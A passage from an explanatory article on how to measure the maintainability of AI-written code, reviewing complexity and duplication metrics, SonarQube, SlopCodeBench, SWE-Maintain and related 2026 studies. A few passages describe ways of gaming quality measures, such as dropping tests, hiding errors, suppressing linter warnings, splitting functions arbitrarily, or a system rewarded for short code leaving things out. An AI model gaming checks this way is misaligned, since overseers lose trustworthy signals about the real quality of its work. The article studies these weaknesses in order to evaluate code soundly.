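    return (after_start(entry, start)
            and before_end(entry, end)
            and right_level(entry, level))
```

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 | 10 |
| Highest complexity of any function | 7 | 3 |
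| Total complexity | 7 | 9 |

The two versions behave the same way, but version 2 looks much simpler if the evaluator reports the complexity of the most complex function, and slightly worse if it reports total complexity. Version 2 is better if other parts of the tool need the three conditions separately. Otherwise, a reader has to follow four functions to understand what used to be in one.

### How a measure can improve while the code gets worse

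Each measure has a blind spot:

| Measure | What it misses | A change that improves the number but not the code |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Whether the copies are deliberate | Adding needless lines that repeat nothing |
| Cyclomatic complexity | Names, and how functions depend on each other | Splitting a function at an arbitrary point |
| Size of the change | What the patch leaves out | Dropping the tests, or hiding an error instead of fixing it |
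| Linter warnings | Any fault that no rule describes | Adding a comment that tells the linter to ignore the line |

Suppose a patch to a 2,000-line tool copies 300 existing lines and adds 100 new ones. If a duplication measure counts both copies, 600 of the 2,400 lines are duplicates, or 25%. Adding 600 lines of useless code that duplicates nothing would lower the figure to 20%.

Warnings can also fall sharply while complexity falls much less. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) had an AI agent clean up three open-source projects by working through the warnings from SonarQube, a widely used code analyser made by their employer, SonarSource. The number of warnings fell by 72% to 88%, but cognitive complexity, a related measure that penalises nested conditions, fell by only 5% to 9% per line of code. Much of the clean-up consisted of small edits, such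 as deleting unused code, and splitting large functions mostly moved their complexity elsewhere.

### When developers prefer the code with more warnings

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) compared tests, SonarQube and developers' opinions on the same programs. They gave three AI models a university assignment to work out the evolutionary tree of several species from raw DNA sequences. Each model received 14 prompts and no starting code, and made three attempts. Seven of the nine programs didn't run at first, so the researchers corrected simple errors by hand before grading the programs.

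SonarQube gave all nine programs an "A" for reliability, security and maintainability, including one that passed none of the seven tests. Ten developers then reviewed one program from each model and chose the one they would rather work with:

| | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| SonarQube warnings | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Developers who chose it | 0 | 6 | 4 |

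The most popular program had the most warnings and passed the fewest tests. Szych and Schwerk suggest that people may prefer well-structured code even if it is less correct, but a six-to-four vote could easily be chance. The rejection of the GPT-4.1 program is firmer evidence, because if all three programs had been equally appealing, there would be only a 2% chance that none of the ten developers chose it. Reviewers criticised its chaotic structure, poor comments and fixed values where there should have been settings, none of which showed in SonarQube's grades.

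The test scores have problems too. All nine programs failed the same two tests, and in both cases the prompt was unclear about what the test required. No program passed everything, so the study can't show how developers would choose between programs that work.

### Extending the same program repeatedly

Maintainability is about future changes, so the most direct way to test it is to change the software. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that does this, whose current version has 36 problems. The version that TechRadar covered in May 2026, in *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality*, had 20.

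Each problem is a series of three to eight specifications, called checkpoints, and there are 196 checkpoints across all the problems. At the first checkpoint, an AI system writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own code from the previous checkpoint, but no record of the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only the program's external behaviour, so the system has to decide how to design the code. The system cannot see the tests.

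One problem is to build a tool that searches source code. The first version only has to search Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches by code structure, the fourth can correct what it finds, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. A system that ties its first version closely to Python has to rewrite large parts of it at the second and fifth checkpoints.

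Orlanski and colleagues report three pass rates. A checkpoint passes the strict standard if the program passes all current tests and all tests from earlier checkpoints, so a single early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. The isolated standard leaves out the earlier tests, and the core standard includes only tests of the main behaviour in the current specification.

### Erosion and verbosity

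The benchmark also has two static measures. Structural erosion shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function f has a mass, which combines its cyclomatic complexity CC with its number of lines:

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\sum_{CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_f \text{mass}(f)}$$

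Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 rules describing wasteful code, such as variables used only once.

Erosion depends heavily on the cutoff. Suppose a program has one 64-line function with a complexity of 15 and two 25-line functions with a complexity of 4 each. The masses are 120, 20 and 20, so erosion is 0.75. Splitting the large function into two halves with a complexity of 8 each reduces erosion to 0, whether or not the halves make sense separately.

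### How the programs changed

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 had the highest strict pass rate, at 14.8% of checkpoints, and the highest isolated rate, at 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest core rate, at 67.3%.

Erosion rose in 77% of the model-problem runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Across all models, the average number of complex functions per program grew from 3.6 to 23.7 between the first and last checkpoints, while the core pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The cost per checkpoint more than doubled.

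In a program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python library to read the user's command-line options. By the last version, Opus had replaced the library with its own loop, which repeated the same two branches of code for each of seven options.

These trends don't show that messy code caused the later failures, because later specifications may be harder. Testing this would require running the same checkpoint from a cleaner starting point.

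Orlanski and colleagues also applied their measures to 473 Python projects on GitHub, sampling up to 30 changes from each project's history:

| | AI systems | GitHub projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
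| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

Verbosity also rose in most of the GitHub projects, although much more slowly. The rates are hard to compare because each step for the AI systems is a complete new specification, while each step for the GitHub projects is the gap between two sampled changes. The comparison of averages is also biased, because the researchers based many of the 137 rules on AI-written code, so the rules could miss wasteful habits more typical of people.

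A high score isn't always a sign of neglect either. Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular machine-learning library, has a verbosity of 0.45, mainly because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

### Prompts that ask for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether instructions could prevent the decline. The plain prompt only told the system to solve the problem. The "anti-slop" prompt listed faults to avoid, such as deep nesting and unnecessary checks. The planning prompt required a plan first, then a simple solution, then a clean-up. Averaged over three GPT models, the results were:

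| | Plain | Anti-slop | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Verbosity | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Strict pass rate | 12.2% | 9.9% | 8.7% |
| Isolated pass rate | 25.9% | 24.3% | 23.5% |
| Core pass rate | 63.4% | 60.5% | 64.3% |
| Cost per checkpoint | $0.96 | $1.10 | $1.04 |

Both prompts produced tidier code from the start, but the code then deteriorated at about the same rate as without the prompts. The one exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, where the code was tidier at the end than at the beginning.

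Tidier code did not pass more tests. The three models passed 58 of 588 checkpoints under the strict standard with the anti-slop prompt, and 72 with the plain prompt. This is weak evidence that the anti-slop prompt reduces correctness, because GPT-5.5 accounts for 11 of the 14 lost checkpoints and results within a problem tend to be correlated. The prompt may also have affected correctness directly, by giving the models more instructions to follow.

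### What the quality measures predict

If erosion and verbosity measure maintainability, they should predict how the next change will go. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how several measures at one checkpoint correlate with the results at the next:

| Measure | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
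| Rule violations per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Number of lines | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will pass. Changing its cutoff and the weight it gives to size strengthened the correlation only to −0.14 at best. A line count predicts both outcomes better, perhaps partly because programs are longest at the late checkpoints, which may also be the hardest.

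Sebastian (2026), a developer at the software company Earendil, also found growth in line count a surprisingly effective measure of sloppy code in his post *If coding is solved, what now?*. But he expects the measure to stop working once anyone optimises for it. A system rewarded for short code can write cramped code or leave things out.

Newer models show the same weak link between tidiness and success. Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists GPT-6 Astra on its *Software Engineering* leaderboard with a strict pass rate of 16.3% and a verbosity of 0.16, below the average for the GitHub projects. GPT-5.6 Sol is more than twice as verbose, at 0.38, but its strict pass rate is 14.3%, only four checkpoints lower. GPT-6 Astra's code looks less tidy when measured by erosion, which is 0.56, well above the GitHub average.

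There is little evidence so far that a lower erosion or verbosity score makes the next change more likely to succeed. This may be because the measures don't capture what makes code hard to extend, or because eight checkpoints are too few for the damage to appear. AI systems may also cope with untidy code better than people do.

### The same task from two starting points

The SWE-Maintain benchmark separates the difficulty of a later task from the effect of the code it starts from. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An AI system attempts the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own earlier work, with the same task and tests both times.

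Five coding systems, each with two models, made 1,996 of these paired attempts. They completed the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When all tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the gap was 14.0 points. Pan and colleagues then divided the attempts by whether the system's own code already failed any earlier test:

| Own code at the start | Attempts | All tests pass, from developers' code | All tests pass, from own code |
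|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Nearly all the harm came from earlier failures that the systems did not repair. In 28% of the failing cases, the system had produced no valid change at the previous step, so a feature was missing. In others, it built on its own mistake. One system split some input text incorrectly in its first change, then reused the faulty code in the second and failed that task too, but it succeeded at the same task when it started from the developers' code.

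Pan and colleagues conclude that AI-written code that passes all earlier tests is as good a starting point as the developers' own code. But for the new task alone, the 95% interval runs from 4.0 points worse to 1.1 points better, so the AI-written code could still be a modestly worse starting point. The projects are also small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes may not be enough for poor design to matter.

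The size, complexity and number of dependent parts of the earlier code did not predict failure on the next task, but there were only 36 such failures to explain. The evidence agrees with SlopCodeBench on one point, that static measures predict little about the next AI-written change. It also suggests that evaluators should prioritize rerunning all the earlier tests after each change, because this reveals most of the damage.

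*SWE-CI* (2026) derives each new requirement by comparing the system's current code with a target version, so earlier decisions affect what the system has to do next. *Needle in the Repo* (2026) uses 21 C++ tasks to test nine aspects of maintainability, including whether a change stays local and whether it reuses existing code.

### If AI systems do the maintaining

John D. Cook's *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes two views of whether code quality still matters. Some people expect that nobody will inspect source code in future, just as few programmers now read the machine instructions their tools produce. If so, they think maintainability as people judge it will stop mattering, and only the software's behaviour will count.

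The results from SWE-Maintain give this view some support, and so does a controlled experiment by Trivedi and Schmitt. They made clean and messy versions of six projects, three by cleaning up messy code and three by degrading clean code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. With scores this high, a ceiling effect could be hiding a difference on harder tasks.

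The opposing view is that people will still need to debug and audit code. They also do most of the maintenance now. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people made about 83% of later modifications to AI-generated files, mostly to add features rather than fix bugs. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that people made almost 90% of later modifying commits. This could change quickly as AI systems take on more of the work.

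How long code survives unchanged is a poor measure of its quality. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* shows that the same AI-written code can appear to last longer than human code or to need changes sooner, depending on the method. In one project, developers or agents later modified 17% of the lines from supervised AI systems and 93% of the human lines. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%. Code may also survive because nobody uses it or because developers are afraid to change it. The choice of AI system also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found larger differences between AI systems than between AI systems and people on several measures of quality and maintenance.

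AI systems may also work more efficiently on clear code. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Claude Code used 7% fewer input tokens on the clean versions and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The reduction in input tokens was largest on tasks that spanned several modules, but the clean version used fewer on only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference. In one project, replacing two huge functions with named helpers let the system find the right place by searching, which cut input tokens by 35%. In another, adding helpers around an unchanged function raised input tokens by 8%.

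The right measure therefore depends on who will make the next change. If people will, the evaluator needs to ask them what they think of the code or time how long they take to repair it, since SonarQube's grades missed what developers disliked. If an AI system will, the evaluator can give it the same follow-up task starting from each of two passing patches, such as A and B in the log-filter example, and compare success, broken features and cost. This takes many runs because even identical runs vary. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, the most expensive of ten identical runs typically used about 2.5 times as many input tokens as the cheapest.
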